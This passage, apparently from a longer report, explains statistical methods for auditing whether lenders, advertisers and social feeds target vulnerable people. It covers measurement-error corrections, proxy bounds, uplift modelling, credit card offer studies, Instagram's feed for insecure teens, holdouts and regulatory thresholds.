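The correction also magnifies chance errors. If the auditor had surveyed a random 200 of many thousands of recipients, the 58% would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the corrected 80% would have one of about 11.

An auditor who skipped the correction and treated the questionnaire's answers as the truth would also get the audit quantity Q wrong, at about 16.4 instead of 28.8. The comparison rule would have to select marked and unmarked people at the same rate, but it could still fill its list with flagged customers the questionnaire had not marked, most of whom are vulnerable.

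### When the mistakes depend on who got an offer

The correction assumes that the questionnaire misclassifies people equally often in both groups, which could easily be false. Someone who has just taken an expensive loan may hide their distress out of shame. Someone who works nights may sleep badly and worry about money without being vulnerable, and a questionnaire that asks about sleep and worry will tend to classify them as vulnerable.

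The second lender, whose flagged customers need credit, shows how much damage this can do. Vulnerable people make up 20% of its customers whether or not they have an offer. Suppose the questionnaire has these error rates there:

| Group | Vulnerable people caught | Others wrongly marked | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with offers | 36 of 40 (90%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 116 (58%) |
| 800 without | 104 of 160 (65%) | 0 of 640 (0%) | 104 (13%) |
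| All 1,000 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 220 (22%) |

The questionnaire marks 58% and 13%, as at the first lender, and its average error rates are still 70% and 10%. A study that tested it on a cross-section of customers would report those averages, and an auditor who relied on them would conclude that 80% of the recipients were vulnerable. These error rates are extreme, but the auditor's data are consistent with them.

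The average error rates alone show only that between 18% and 88% of offer recipients are vulnerable. These rates imply that 140 of the 220 marked people and 60 of the 780 unmarked people are vulnerable. In any group of n people, if a have an offer and b are vulnerable, the number of vulnerable people with an offer is at least a + b − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. Of the marked people, 116 have offers, so between 36 and 116 of these recipients are vulnerable. Of the unmarked people, 84 have offers, so between 0 and 60 of these recipients are vulnerable. In total, between 36 and 176 of the 200 recipients are vulnerable.

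*Econometric Inference with Machine-Learned Proxies* (Li, 2026) develops a much more general version of this calculation for traits that a machine-learning model has predicted from text, images or other complex data. It needs a validation sample that contains both the prediction and the true trait, but not necessarily the decisions under study. The method does not assume, as earlier ones often did, that the prediction is unrelated to the study's other variables once the true trait is known. Li considers that assumption hard to justify because the raw data behind the prediction may also contain information about those variables. Without it, the result is usually a range. A poor prediction widens the range but does not make it invalid, and keeping more of the model output, such as probabilities or the predictions of several competing models, can narrow it.

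The auditor can also remove the problem by having a clinician assess some people from each group and calculating a separate error rate for each. Giving the questionnaire before the offers go out would prevent the offer from changing the answers, but it would not help with the night workers.

### Linking the lender's records to an outside survey

An auditor who cannot question the lender's customers may be able to use a survey of other people. Audits for racial discrimination have long relied on a similar method, because American lenders may not collect applicants' race for most loans other than mortgages. Regulators have guessed race from surnames and addresses using census data, and in one case these guesses supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank.

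Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, treat this as a problem of combining two datasets. The lender's dataset contains decisions and some proxies, and the outside dataset contains the same proxies and the trait, so neither contains both the decision and the trait. They prove that the gap between groups is generally not identified, however large the datasets are, unless the proxies perfectly predict either the trait or the decision. They also derive the narrowest bounds that the data allow. For a simple gap in offer rates, applying the counting rule above separately to people with each value of the proxy gives these bounds.

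The width depends heavily on which record the two datasets share. In the loan example, suppose that 300 customers have low balances, and that 120 of them are vulnerable and 105 of them have one of the 200 offers. Suppose also that 200 customers have missed a payment somewhere, and that 170 of them are vulnerable and 150 of them have offers. The table shows what an auditor could conclude from each record about the difference in offer rates between vulnerable customers and others.

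| Record in both datasets | Vulnerable people with an offer | Gap in offer rates |
|---|---|---|
| None, only totals | 0 to 200 | −25 to 100 points |
| Low balance | 0 to 185 | −25 to 91 points |
| Missed payments | 120 to 180 | 50 to 88 points |
| Late-night flag | 160 | 75 points |

Low balances are almost useless here, although vulnerable people are clearly more likely to have them. Missed payments are informative enough to show heavy selection of vulnerable people. The late-night flag gives an exact answer because it determines who gets an offer.

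A common shortcut assumes that offers are unrelated to the trait among people with the same proxy value. With low balance as the proxy, the estimate would be about 53 vulnerable people on the list and a gap of 8 points instead of 75. The shortcut fails because the lender selects on something else that is correlated with vulnerability, which is what the audit is supposed to detect. Kallus and colleagues warn that the proxies in both datasets are usually too few to capture every connection between the trait and the decision.

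All the rows also assume that survey takers and customers with the same proxy value are equally likely to be vulnerable. An auditor cannot confirm this from the lender's records. If it is false, the survey can mislead the auditor in the same way as model C, which was trained on the first lender's customers and was wrong about the second's.

Real data have given both useless and useful ranges. Kallus and colleagues tested their method on 14,903 mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. Using county, income or both as proxies, every range contained the true gap in approval rates, but also zero. Little of the width was due to chance, so more applications would hardly have narrowed the ranges. They also tested an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using genetic variants related to both race and dose as proxies. These proxies were strong enough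 to show that the algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose than other patients who needed one. Ordinary commercial records seem more likely to be weak proxies for vulnerability, like county and income, than strong ones, like the genetic variants.

### What happens when auditors treat guesses as facts

Many audits ignore the ranges and put the guessed race directly into the analysis. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested this practice on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina whose self-reported race is on record. The study assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group, sex and postcode, and guessed each voter's race from their name and address. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' by reported race and $3.42 higher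 by guessed race. For Asian voters, the gap shrank from $2.04 by reported race to $1.77 by guessed race.

Two effects pull in different directions. Of the 379,681 voters whom the method classed as Black, 82,036 had reported being White. When a guessed group contains members of other groups, its average is a mixture:

```
average of guessed group j = Σ (people from true group k classed as j × average of k)
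                             / (everyone classed as j)
```

White voters had the lowest premiums, so those wrongly guessed to be Black lowered the average for that group. This alone would have reduced the Black–White gap to $1.71. But both the mistakes and the premiums were also related to neighbourhood. A White voter in a mostly Black area is more likely to be guessed Black, and if premiums there are high, this inflates the apparent gap. Xin and colleagues conclude that guessed race can hide real disparities or falsely signal unfairness, and that auditors should use it as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure. They also suggest having a trusted third party hold the real data.

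The same could happen with vulnerability. If an auditor estimates vulnerability from how deprived a customer's neighbourhood is, and the lender advertises in certain neighbourhoods, the auditor's errors will be related to the offers.

Turning a probability into a yes-or-no label adds further error. Suppose a model gives 200 of the lender's customers a 60% chance of being vulnerable and the other 800 a 10% chance, and that these figures are right on average. Suppose also that in a randomized trial, the offer raises purchases by 15.4 percentage points in the high-score group and 3.4 points in the low-score group. An auditor who labels everyone above 50% vulnerable will report that the offer raises purchases by 12 points more among vulnerable people, when the true difference is 24 points. The auditor can recover the true difference by dividing the 12 points by the difference in probability,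 0.6 − 0.1.

Kurbucz works out this distortion for any number of groups and shows that the reported margin of error can also be misleading. In one simulation, converting probabilities into labels made the 95% confidence intervals 39% narrower, and they contained the true value only 1% of the time. An audit based on labels may therefore look more precise than one based on probabilities, yet almost always miss the true value.

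In a test on 464,700 voters in one North Carolina county, Hispanic voters' turnout was 0.551 standard deviations below White voters' within the same precinct. The estimated gap was 0.520 using probabilities based on surnames and 0.454 using labels based on the same surnames. The result for Asian voters was similar. The gap for Black voters was small, and the labels gave a closer estimate of it than the probabilities did.

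The probabilities can be used correctly only if they are accurate among people with the same background and don't help predict the outcome once a person's true group is known. Surnames probably come close to meeting the second condition, since a name has little influence on turnout. In an audit of racial gaps in income, Kurbucz used a model that predicted race partly from occupation, which predicts income even among people of the same race. One combination of the gaps came out more than seven times too large. Correcting the probabilities with a labelled sample did not help, because their accuracy was not the main problem.

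A vulnerability score based on sleep and spending habits looks more like occupation than like surnames, because both habits may be related to borrowing for reasons other than vulnerability, as late-night activity is at the second lender.

### Using several signs of a hidden state

Under strict conditions, an auditor without a good questionnaire can use several weak signs of vulnerability instead. Three yes-or-no signs divide customers into eight combinations, whose shares give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of customers who are vulnerable, and a catch rate and false alarm rate for each sign. Two signs are too few because they give only three numbers for five unknowns. The calculation with three signs works only if each sign distinguishes vulnerable customers from the rest and the signs are unrelated to each other within each group.

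Related methods deal with a hidden confounder, such as the lasting vulnerability that may raise both distress and purchases in the message trial. Cheng and colleagues cite a result by Miao and others that a causal effect can be identified with at least two independent proxies for the confounder that satisfy a rank condition. Roughly, the proxies must vary enough to distinguish the confounder's levels; a yes-or-no proxy, for instance, could not separate mild, moderate and severe vulnerability. Cheng and colleagues admit that their method, which reconstructs the confounder only approximately, gives weak support for firm causal conclusions.

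These conditions are hard to defend for psychological states. Signs of distress affect each other, as when poor sleep weakens impulse control and leads to more spending. Two questionnaires that someone fills in during the same bad hour will tend to err in the same direction, while two filled in a week apart may measure different states. Vulnerability also may not divide people into a few distinct groups.

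Even if the conditions hold, the calculation finds whatever the signs have in common, which may not be vulnerability. At the second lender, late-night activity, frequent loan searches and low balances may all reflect a need for credit. The method would then find a hidden group of people who need credit, and an auditor who chose the signs with vulnerability in mind might mislabel that group as vulnerable. A clinician would still have to assess some of its members to check whether they are.

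When vulnerability is a hidden mediator, measurement error can also shrink the estimated indirect effect. In the message trial, suppose the auditor measures distress with a questionnaire that, as before, flags 70% of distressed people and 10% of others. Measured distress rises from 22% after the neutral message to 40% after the emotional one, while true distress rises from 20% to 50%. Purchase rates also differ less between people with and without measured distress than between people with and without true distress. The mediation formula then puts the indirect effect at 0.034 instead of 0.09 and assigns the rest to the direct effect, so a lender that sells by frightening people would seem to sell mostly by other means.

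If the auditor knows the error rates and they don't depend on the message or the purchase, applying the correction separately to buyers and non-buyers restores the figure of 0.09. If the catch rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, the indirect effect lies between about 0.07 and 0.14. The auditor could instead combine several behavioural signs of distress, but this is riskier because the message may change those signs directly. For example, a countdown clock can make people click faster whether or not it distresses them.

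### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Measurement error is not the only reason the data may fail to determine a single value for a path-specific or indirect effect. In the earlier example where debt also causes late-night activity, the forbidden effect could be anywhere from 0.068 to 0.158. A hidden common cause widens such ranges further, and without some limit on its strength, the data may rule out very little.

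Sensitivity analysis supplies a limit and then varies it. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects when a hidden cause links the sensitive trait to the decision, to a mediator or to a recorded background variable. They use a family of models that includes a simple one by Tan (2006), which is enough for the loan example. It sets a number Γ (gamma) and assumes that, among people with the same recorded background,

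```
1/Γ ≤ (odds of vulnerability given the hidden cause) / (odds of vulnerability) ≤ Γ
```

A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding. A Γ of 2 means that learning about the hidden cause could at most double or halve the odds that somebody is vulnerable.

For the lender whose program weighs the flag and debt separately, the effect through the flag was 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.45. The 5% is the flag rate of other customers, and it stands in for the unknown rate that vulnerable customers would have if they were not vulnerable. With hidden confounding, that rate could be up to Γ times larger or smaller:

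| Γ | Flag rate of vulnerable customers if they were not vulnerable | Effect through the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.5% to 10% | 0.42 to 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.25% to 20% | 0.36 to 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.3% to 80% | 0 to 0.48 |

The range first includes zero when Γ is 16. Schröder and colleagues recommend finding this point when the strength of hidden confounding is unknown. They also suggest judging how strong it could plausibly be by comparison with recorded variables. High debt is twice as common among vulnerable customers as among others (60% against 30%), so it doubles the odds of vulnerability. To account for the whole effect, a hidden cause would have to change the odds far more than debt does, which is unlikely but not impossible. In the earlier example where night work causes both isolation and late-night activity, the records look the same but the true effect through the flag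 is zero.

The message trial allows a similar check. Suppose the auditor did not measure distress beforehand, and let a be the purchase rate after the emotional message among people who would have been distressed anyway. Under the same assumptions as in the calculation with the earlier measurement, the indirect effect is

```
0.17 − 0.2 × a
```

It reaches zero if a is 0.85. These people buy at a rate of 0.30 after the neutral message, so the emotional message would have to nearly triple their purchases for induced distress to play no part. A regulator can discuss whether that is believable much more easily than whether "sequential ignorability" holds.

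Schröder and colleagues also use their bounds to train neural networks. Their method limits the largest unfair effect possible at a chosen level of hidden confounding, rather than the estimated effect. In one simulation, the direct effect lay between 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary model, between 0.05 and 0.06 for a model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden confounding, and between 0.00 and 0.01 for theirs. They also trained a model on data about American drug offenders, and it predicted prison sentences of similar length for white and non-white offenders. The true effects in that dataset are unknown, so only the simulations can confirm that the bounds contain the true effects. In the simulations, they do so only when Γ is set high enough.

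The framework assumes that the sensitive trait is recorded. For vulnerability, an auditor would have to account for uncertainty from both a noisy questionnaire and hidden causes. The simplest way is to repeat the whole calculation for each plausible catch rate and report the lowest and highest results.

### Reporting a range that includes zero

A range that includes zero does not show that the effect is zero. In the mortgage data that Kallus and colleagues studied, their ranges included zero, but the true gaps, which they could check, were not zero. They argue that a wide range is still useful as a warning against drawing conclusions from poor data. The middle of such a range is not a best estimate either, because nothing in the data makes it more likely than the ends.

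The width of the range also matters. If an auditor finds that the gap in offer rates lies between −1 and 1 percentage points, there is little or no selection of vulnerable people by the lender. A range from −3 to 85 points is consistent with both no selection and heavy selection. A report that described both results as "no significant disparity" would be misleading.

It helps to show which assumption moves the range away from zero. For the questionnaire at the first lender, the report could contain this table:

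| What the auditor assumes about the questionnaire | Gap in the share who are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Catches 70% and wrongly marks 10%, averaged over all customers | −3 to 85 points |
| Wrongly marks 10% and catches 60% to 80%, equally in both groups | 64 to 90 points |
| Wrongly marks 10% and catches 70%, equally in both groups | 75 points |

The result depends far more on the assumption that the questionnaire works equally well in both groups than on the exact catch rate. The lender's lawyers will challenge that assumption, and a clinician can test it by assessing people from both groups. Surveying ten times as many customers with the same questionnaire would not narrow the range in the first row. The auditor should therefore report the margin for chance separately from the range due to missing information.

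A claimant who has to prove selection in court has not done so if the range includes zero under every assumption the judge accepts. But if the upper end of the range would be serious, a regulator with the power to demand data has good reason to order the missing measurement, particularly when the lender chose not to collect it.

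## Auditing advertisements, credit offers and feeds

The lender tested its offer on flagged and unflagged customers and then wrote to the group that responded more. Marketers call this **uplift modelling**. An uplift model ranks people by how much an action changes their behaviour, while an ordinary response model ranks them by how likely they are to buy. Someone who renews a loan every month whether or not the lender writes ranks near the top in a response model and near the bottom in an uplift model.

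### How uplift modelling can rank people by susceptibility

Shchetkina and Berman describe the usual procedure. A firm runs a randomized trial, trains a model to predict from each person's record what they would do with and without the offer, and subtracts:

```
uplift(x) = P(purchase | offer, x) − P(purchase | no offer, x)
```

Here x is everything in a customer's record. In the loan example, the offer raises purchases by 25 percentage points among vulnerable customers and by 1 point among others. If p(x) is the chance that a customer with record x is vulnerable, then

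```
uplift(x) = 0.25 × p(x) + 0.01 × (1 − p(x)) = 0.01 + 0.24 × p(x)
```

Ranking customers by uplift therefore ranks them by their chance of being vulnerable. Anyone who knew the two response rates could convert a score of 0.202 into an 80% chance of being vulnerable. At the second lender, whose flagged customers need credit, the same scores would rank people by need. Real scores combine everything that makes a person easy to influence, including need, loneliness and ignorance of cheaper loans.

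More personal data can make such a model more effective. Shchetkina and Berman found that personalizing vaccination messages gained much more in one of their two trials than in the other, and they attribute much of the difference to richer records about the recipients. But they also cite a study in which machine-learning methods did anywhere from 31% worse to 15% better than giving everyone the best single treatment. An auditor should therefore check that a firm's model works before claiming that the firm profits from it. The firm will often already have the evidence, because training an uplift model normally requires a randomized trial.

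### What firms do when they can identify naive customers

A firm can also profit from people who respond to an offer no more than others do. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) models firms that separate naive customers, who don't foresee some of the charges they will pay, from sophisticated ones, who foresee them all. Naivety is narrower than vulnerability, but the model makes a prediction that an auditor can check.

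In their example, a bank charges an account fee and a further fee for each dollar of overdraft. Some customers overdraw by $2 more than the rest at any given price. They may value the convenience, or they may mistime their bills and overdraw by mistake. If a quarter of customers are heavy overdrafters and the bank cannot tell who they are, its best prices are the same under both explanations. Once it can identify them, the prices differ:

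| Who gets the account | Account fee | Fee per dollar overdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if the bank cannot tell customers apart | $4.13 | $0.50 |
| Heavy overdrafters who value overdrafts | $11.00 | $0 |
| Heavy overdrafters who overdraw by mistake | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| The other customers, once the bank has separated them | $5.00 | $0 |

Customers who value overdrafts will pay for them in advance, so the bank drops the overdraft fee, which would discourage them from overdrawing. If customers don't expect to overdraw, they won't pay in advance, and the bank can make money from them only through later charges. An auditor who finds that a bank offers a low initial price and high later charges to the customers most likely to overdraw therefore has some reason to suspect that the bank is profiting from their mistakes.

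A bank can exploit naive customers without earning high profits, so auditors can't rely on profits to detect it. In the model, competition leaves the overdraft fee unchanged because naive customers ignore it when they compare banks. Banks compete by cutting the account fee instead. If competing banks learn who is naive, naive customers and the rest both end up worse off, and the banks still earn nothing extra.

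Comparing offers can also miss the problem. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe car dealers who sell useless extras, such as rust-proofing, that only naive buyers accept. The dealers gain nothing by treating buyers differently, so they give everyone the same sales pitch. In this case, the reliance claim would be true even though the selection claim would be false.

An auditor must also know which outcome a firm's software predicts. In the model, naive and sophisticated customers expect the same costs when they open an account, so they accept offers equally often. Software could therefore tell them apart by predicting profit but not by predicting acceptance.

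### Which households get credit card offers with hidden fees

Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledged that direct evidence of such discrimination was limited. Some of the best evidence comes from credit cards, which American issuers have mostly sold by post. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, studied more than 1.3 million offers that a representative panel of households received between 1999 and 2016. A market research firm paid the households to hand over their mail. Software then extracted each offer's terms and recorded where they appeared, how large the type was and how difficult the text was.

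The main analysis covers 849,672 offers from before 2008. Ru and Schoar compared households by education, which they treat as a sign of financial literacy, and held income, age, household composition, state and card issuer constant. Compared with households that had not finished high school, those with graduate degrees received offers with

- late fees that were $0.65 lower, against an average of $33.19
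- fees for exceeding the credit limit that were $1.18 lower, against an average of $30.16
- a low introductory interest rate 4.8 percentage points less often
- annual fees that were nearly 12% higher.

Only about 6% of all offers mentioned late fees on the front page, and the most educated households were 2.6 percentage points more likely to get such an offer. The least educated households also got more offers that were inferior on all 14 measured terms to another offer sent to similar households in the same year.

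The naivety model predicts this pattern of low initial prices and higher later charges. The main rival explanation is that less educated people are short of money and want to postpone payment. Ru and Schoar answer that an issuer targeting such customers would advertise the later terms instead of hiding them. Richer households also got higher late fees than poorer ones with the same education, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Adding credit scores in a separate version of the data hardly changed the results.

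Ru and Schoar also studied what happened when states raised unemployment benefits by at least 10% in a year, which made borrowers less likely to default. Issuers increased the share of offers with low introductory rates by about 19% and raised late fees by 2.7%. This shift towards deferred fees was stronger for households without a college education. They conclude that issuers exploit misunderstanding more when the customers who misunderstand are more likely to repay. More generous benefits may also have changed what customers wanted from a card, but customers are unlikely to have wanted higher late fees.

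The study supports the selection claim, though the differences in fees are small and education is a rough guide to who is vulnerable. Its support for reliance is indirect because the data contain offers but not who accepted them or which fees they paid, so they are not enough to calculate the audit quantity Q. An issuer might also have arrived at this pattern by testing letters and keeping the profitable ones, without considering education. That would be relevant to intent, but it would not make the issuer less reliant on misunderstanding.

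Showing harm requires other evidence. Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025) found in *Behavioral Cross-Selling* that store credit cards account for 17% of card balances in their data but 45% of missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. These fees cost customers money, but the figures do not link the fees to education or to the design of an offer.

### What Instagram showed teenagers who felt bad about their bodies

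In October 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed an internal study by Meta, Instagram's owner. According to Deccan Chronicle's reprint, *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Meta's researchers then manually reviewed a sample of what each teenager saw there over three months.

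Content related to eating disorders, such as posts judging body types, made up 10.5% of what was shown to the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, compared with 3.3% for the others. If all the teenagers saw the same number of posts, these 223, about a fifth of the total, received 43% of this material. A broader category of troubling content, including risky behaviour and suffering, made up 27% of what they saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

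This is good evidence that the feeds differed, but the difference has at least three possible explanations. Instagram's software may have detected signs of insecurity and responded to them. The posts may have made the teenagers feel bad. Or teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for such posts. Meta's researchers mention this last possibility and say they could not establish the causal direction. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the first explanation, noting that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed rather than searches. But what people follow and linger on also affects what the feed shows them.

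The study therefore supports the selection claim only in the weak sense that vulnerable teenagers saw more of this content. It contains no evidence on reliance, because the published figures don't show whether these posts kept anyone on Instagram longer. Its evidence on harm is an association that agrees with earlier internal research at Meta, but the causation could run in either direction.

### Paired test accounts

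Researchers can separate the software's behaviour from the teenagers' by controlling the accounts themselves. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Instagram recommended accounts full of images of underweight women to users who showed an interest in getting thin. Some of these accounts listed goal weights as low as 77 pounds. A paired test would add a comparison between accounts with the same stated age and the same follows. In each of many pairs, one account lingers on diet posts and the other lingers equally long on cooking posts.

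The difference between their later feeds measures the effect of that behaviour on what the system shows. The auditor also needs some pairs that behave identically, to learn how much two feeds differ by chance. If lingering on cooking multiplies cooking posts as much as lingering on diets multiplies diet posts, the software probably treats dieting like any other interest, as Strümke and colleagues suspected of such systems. Removing a hidden "insecurity score" would then achieve nothing, and the platform would need to limit how strongly the software responds to dieting.

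Test accounts cannot show how insecure teenagers behave, because the auditor scripts the accounts' behavior. They also cannot show whether the posts hurt anyone or whether insecure teenagers respond to them more than other teenagers do.

### Randomized holdouts

A holdout is a random group of people for whom a firm switches personalization off. Suppose each lender randomly splits its 1,000 customers into two halves and makes 100 offers in each. The optimizer chooses the recipients in one half, and a lottery chooses them in the other. At both lenders, about 9.0% of customers in the optimizer's half can be expected to borrow, against 6.2% in the lottery half. The difference measures the effect of personalization and, scaled up to all 1,000 customers, equals the targeting gain of 28.8 purchases.

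An auditor can tell the two lenders apart by measuring customers' vulnerability before the offers go out. At the first lender, personalization raises the purchase rate of vulnerable customers from 10% to 25% and slightly lowers everyone else's. At the second, it raises the rate in both groups from 6.2% to 9.0%. Adding this measurement to a holdout shows which customers' purchases produce the gain, but not why those customers buy.

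If the firm follows both halves for long enough, the same experiment can test for harm. But only the firm can run it, and it works less well for a feed than for a mailing list, because a random feed has its own effects on users. People in the holdout may also see posts that friends pass on from their personalized feeds.

### Comparing a feed with an unfiltered one

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose that each user's baseline be the feed they would see without filtering, such as posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. The platform may filter, but the result must be close enough to the baseline that the user would make similar decisions after seeing either feed. An auditor can test this by querying the filtering algorithm, without access to its code or to private data about users.

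They chose this standard partly for legal reasons. American law gives platforms broad immunity for what users post, and the Supreme Court has tended to strike down rules that restrict speech indirectly. A rule that compares a feed with the user's own choices does not require the government to decide which posts are harmful.

The comparison separates what filtering adds from what a user chose, which was not possible in Meta's study. If posts related to eating disorders made up 10% of the insecure teenagers' unfiltered feeds, filtering would account for almost none of the 10.5% they saw, but if the unfiltered share were 3%, filtering would account for most of it.

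But the baseline includes whatever the user follows. Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys conspiracy theories, whose filtered feed may still contain them, and recommend combining their rule with others. The same limit applies to a teenager who follows dieting accounts. The baseline may also reflect the platform's earlier influence. If Instagram recommended those accounts, the audit will still count them as the teenager's own choice and underestimate the platform's effect. Advertisements and loan offers have no natural unfiltered version to serve as a baseline, because nobody follows a lender to receive them.

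### Swapping the advertisements that people see

An auditor can create a comparison for advertisements by swapping them between people. *Broadening the Algorithm Auditing Lens to Investigate Targeted Advertising* (Lam, 2023) describes an experiment in which 244 paid volunteers installed a browser extension. In the first week, the extension recorded the advertisements they saw. In the second, it paired people at random and showed each person advertisements aimed at their partner.

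People's own advertisements did better on every measure, including clicks, recognition and interest. But the partner's advertisements did better at the end of the second week than before that week began. Lam takes this as evidence that much of targeting's success may come from repetition. If so, a firm that keeps showing gambling advertisements to the same people could be creating part of the response that its model treats as a lasting interest.

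The swap isolates the value of matching particular advertisements to particular people, because it keeps the same collection of advertisements and changes only who receives each one. To study vulnerability, an auditor could first measure it, then pair each vulnerable person with someone who is not vulnerable. If advertisements aimed at vulnerable people worked much better on them than on their partners, while other advertisements worked about equally well on both, that would support the reliance claim. The auditor would still need to rule out ordinary differences in taste.

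Such a test could send a problem gambler's casino advertisements to somebody who has just stopped gambling, so the auditor should exclude advertisements for dangerous products or replace them with neutral ones. Clicks and interest over two weeks are also weak evidence about later debts.

### Why people who opt out are a poor control group

In August 2026 a federal court approved Meta's multibillion-dollar settlement with state attorneys general over harm to young people. As part of the settlement, Instagram now lets teenagers aged 13 to 17 choose a chronological feed of only the accounts they follow, according to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026). Parents who supervise an account can make this feed the default, and teenagers who choose it can still open the algorithmic one.

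Comparing teenagers who opt out with those who don't is an unreliable way to measure the feed's effect, because the two groups will differ in ways the feed didn't cause. Insecure teenagers may opt out because the algorithm upsets them, or the ones who opt out may mostly have attentive parents and few problems.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are vulnerable. On the algorithmic feed, 50% of them often feel bad about their bodies, compared with 40% on the unfiltered one. Among the other 800, it is 10% on either feed. The algorithm's true average effect is therefore an increase of 2 percentage points. The comparison can give very different answers:

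| Who opts out | Often feel bad: opted out | Often feel bad: stayed | Apparent effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable, 50 others | 30% | 15% | −15 points |
| 10 vulnerable, 140 others | 12% | 19% | +7 points |

In the first row, a harmful algorithm seems to protect people, and in the second it seems more than three times as harmful as it actually is.

Teenagers abroad are not a clean control group either. Bell (2026), in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, reports that the option exists only in the United States, but American teenagers are also getting other protections. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) lists a daily time limit, an overnight lockout and hidden like counts, which Meta has six months to introduce. Comparing teenagers across countries, or 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, would measure the combined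 effect of the opt-out and these protections.

Meta could get a better answer by showing a random half of teenagers a prominent invitation to opt out of the algorithmic feed. Suppose 25% of the invited teenagers opt out, compared with 5% of the rest, and the share who often feel bad is 1 percentage point lower in the invited half. The invitation leads an extra 20% to opt out, so opting out lowers their chance of often feeling bad by an average of 1/0.20 = 5 percentage points. This assumes that the invitation affects feelings only by getting teenagers to opt out, and that it discourages nobody from doing so. The result applies to teenagers whom an invitation can persuade, which may exclude those most attached to the algorithm.

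### Turning a disparity into a threshold

All these designs produce a number, and a regulator has to decide what to do when it is too high. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements is a useful precedent. *Auditing as policy* (O'Neill, 2023) uses it to illustrate an approach with three steps: name a group and a harm, choose a measurement, and set rules for reporting it. The settlement names race and gender bias in who sees certain advertisements, defines a statistical measure of it, and sets a reporting schedule with thresholds that Meta must meet. The government does not have to prove intent each time or understand the algorithm.

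A regulator could limit the difference between the percentage of offer recipients who are vulnerable and the percentage of all eligible people who are. On the lender's original list, 80% of recipients are vulnerable, compared with 20% of customers, a difference of 60 points. A limit of 10 points would allow 60 vulnerable recipients out of 200. Extra purchases would fall from 40.4 to 16.4, leaving the lender a sixth of its targeting gain. Unlike the ceiling on mutual information that Swisher proposed, this limit reduces the gain in proportion to the disparity.

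Finding out who is vulnerable is still the hardest part, and a noisy questionnaire could understate the disparity. An independent body could survey a panel of volunteers and give the platform only the totals. Meta's study shows that something like this is feasible for a feed.

Measuring the content may be as difficult. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive material that its researchers found by hand. A regulator that relied on those tools to enforce a threshold would miss almost all such material. The regulator would have to limit both the total amount of this content and the difference between groups, because a platform could otherwise comply by showing more of it to everyone.

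The threshold should apply only to particular products. Vulnerable people probably ought to see more advertisements for free debt advice, which a general limit would block. O'Neill thinks nobody can audit something as broad as Facebook's feed comprehensively, and suggests examining one group and one harm at a time, such as disordered eating among teenagers. A limit for high-cost loans or gambling offers is similarly narrow and seems workable. It would catch a model like the one in RTM's case that singled out unusually active gamblers, if enough of them were addicted.

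Even then, the limit would apply only to who is selected, so a lender could satisfy it by sending the offer to everybody or by padding its list with people who never open their emails. The regulator would therefore also need holdout results showing how many of the extra sales come from vulnerable customers.

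## Auditing the allocation of benefits, care and enforcement

A cap on the share of vulnerable recipients may suit high-cost loans, but it would ruin a programme meant to help vulnerable people. Suppose the lender has 200 places in a free debt-advice scheme, and advice lowers the chance of a missed payment by 25 percentage points for vulnerable customers and by 1 point for others. The late-night flag would again pick out 160 vulnerable customers. The audit quantity Q would again be 28.8, now counted in missed payments avoided, and a high value would be desirable. An auditor would worry more about the 40 vulnerable customers without the flag, who would get no advice.

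In other kinds of allocation, the harm comes from being selected, as when a tax office decides whom to audit or an insurer decides whose claims to refuse. Anyone auditing an allocation system therefore has to establish first whether selection helps or hurts people, and then whether the system's objective measures what happens to those it selects.

### Helping the people at most risk or the people who gain most

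Agencies often rank people by risk because they can predict risk from past records without running an experiment. They could instead rank people by how much the help would improve their outcomes, which is uplift modelling with the recipient's welfare as the objective.

For each of five randomized trials, Sharma and Wilder trained one model to predict how people would fare without help and another to predict how much they would gain from it, then estimated the average benefit to the people each method would select. Ranking by predicted benefit was significantly better than ranking by predicted outcome without help only in a trial of small kindergarten classes. In the other four, the data seem to have been too limited to predict who would gain.

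They also simulated a much more accurate model by giving it part of the outcome in advance. Ranking by benefit then did better in all five trials, partly because the ranking used the same outcomes later used to evaluate it. Where ranking by benefit did better, a policymaker would usually have had to weight the welfare of someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as heavily as that of someone at the 25th to prefer ranking by risk.

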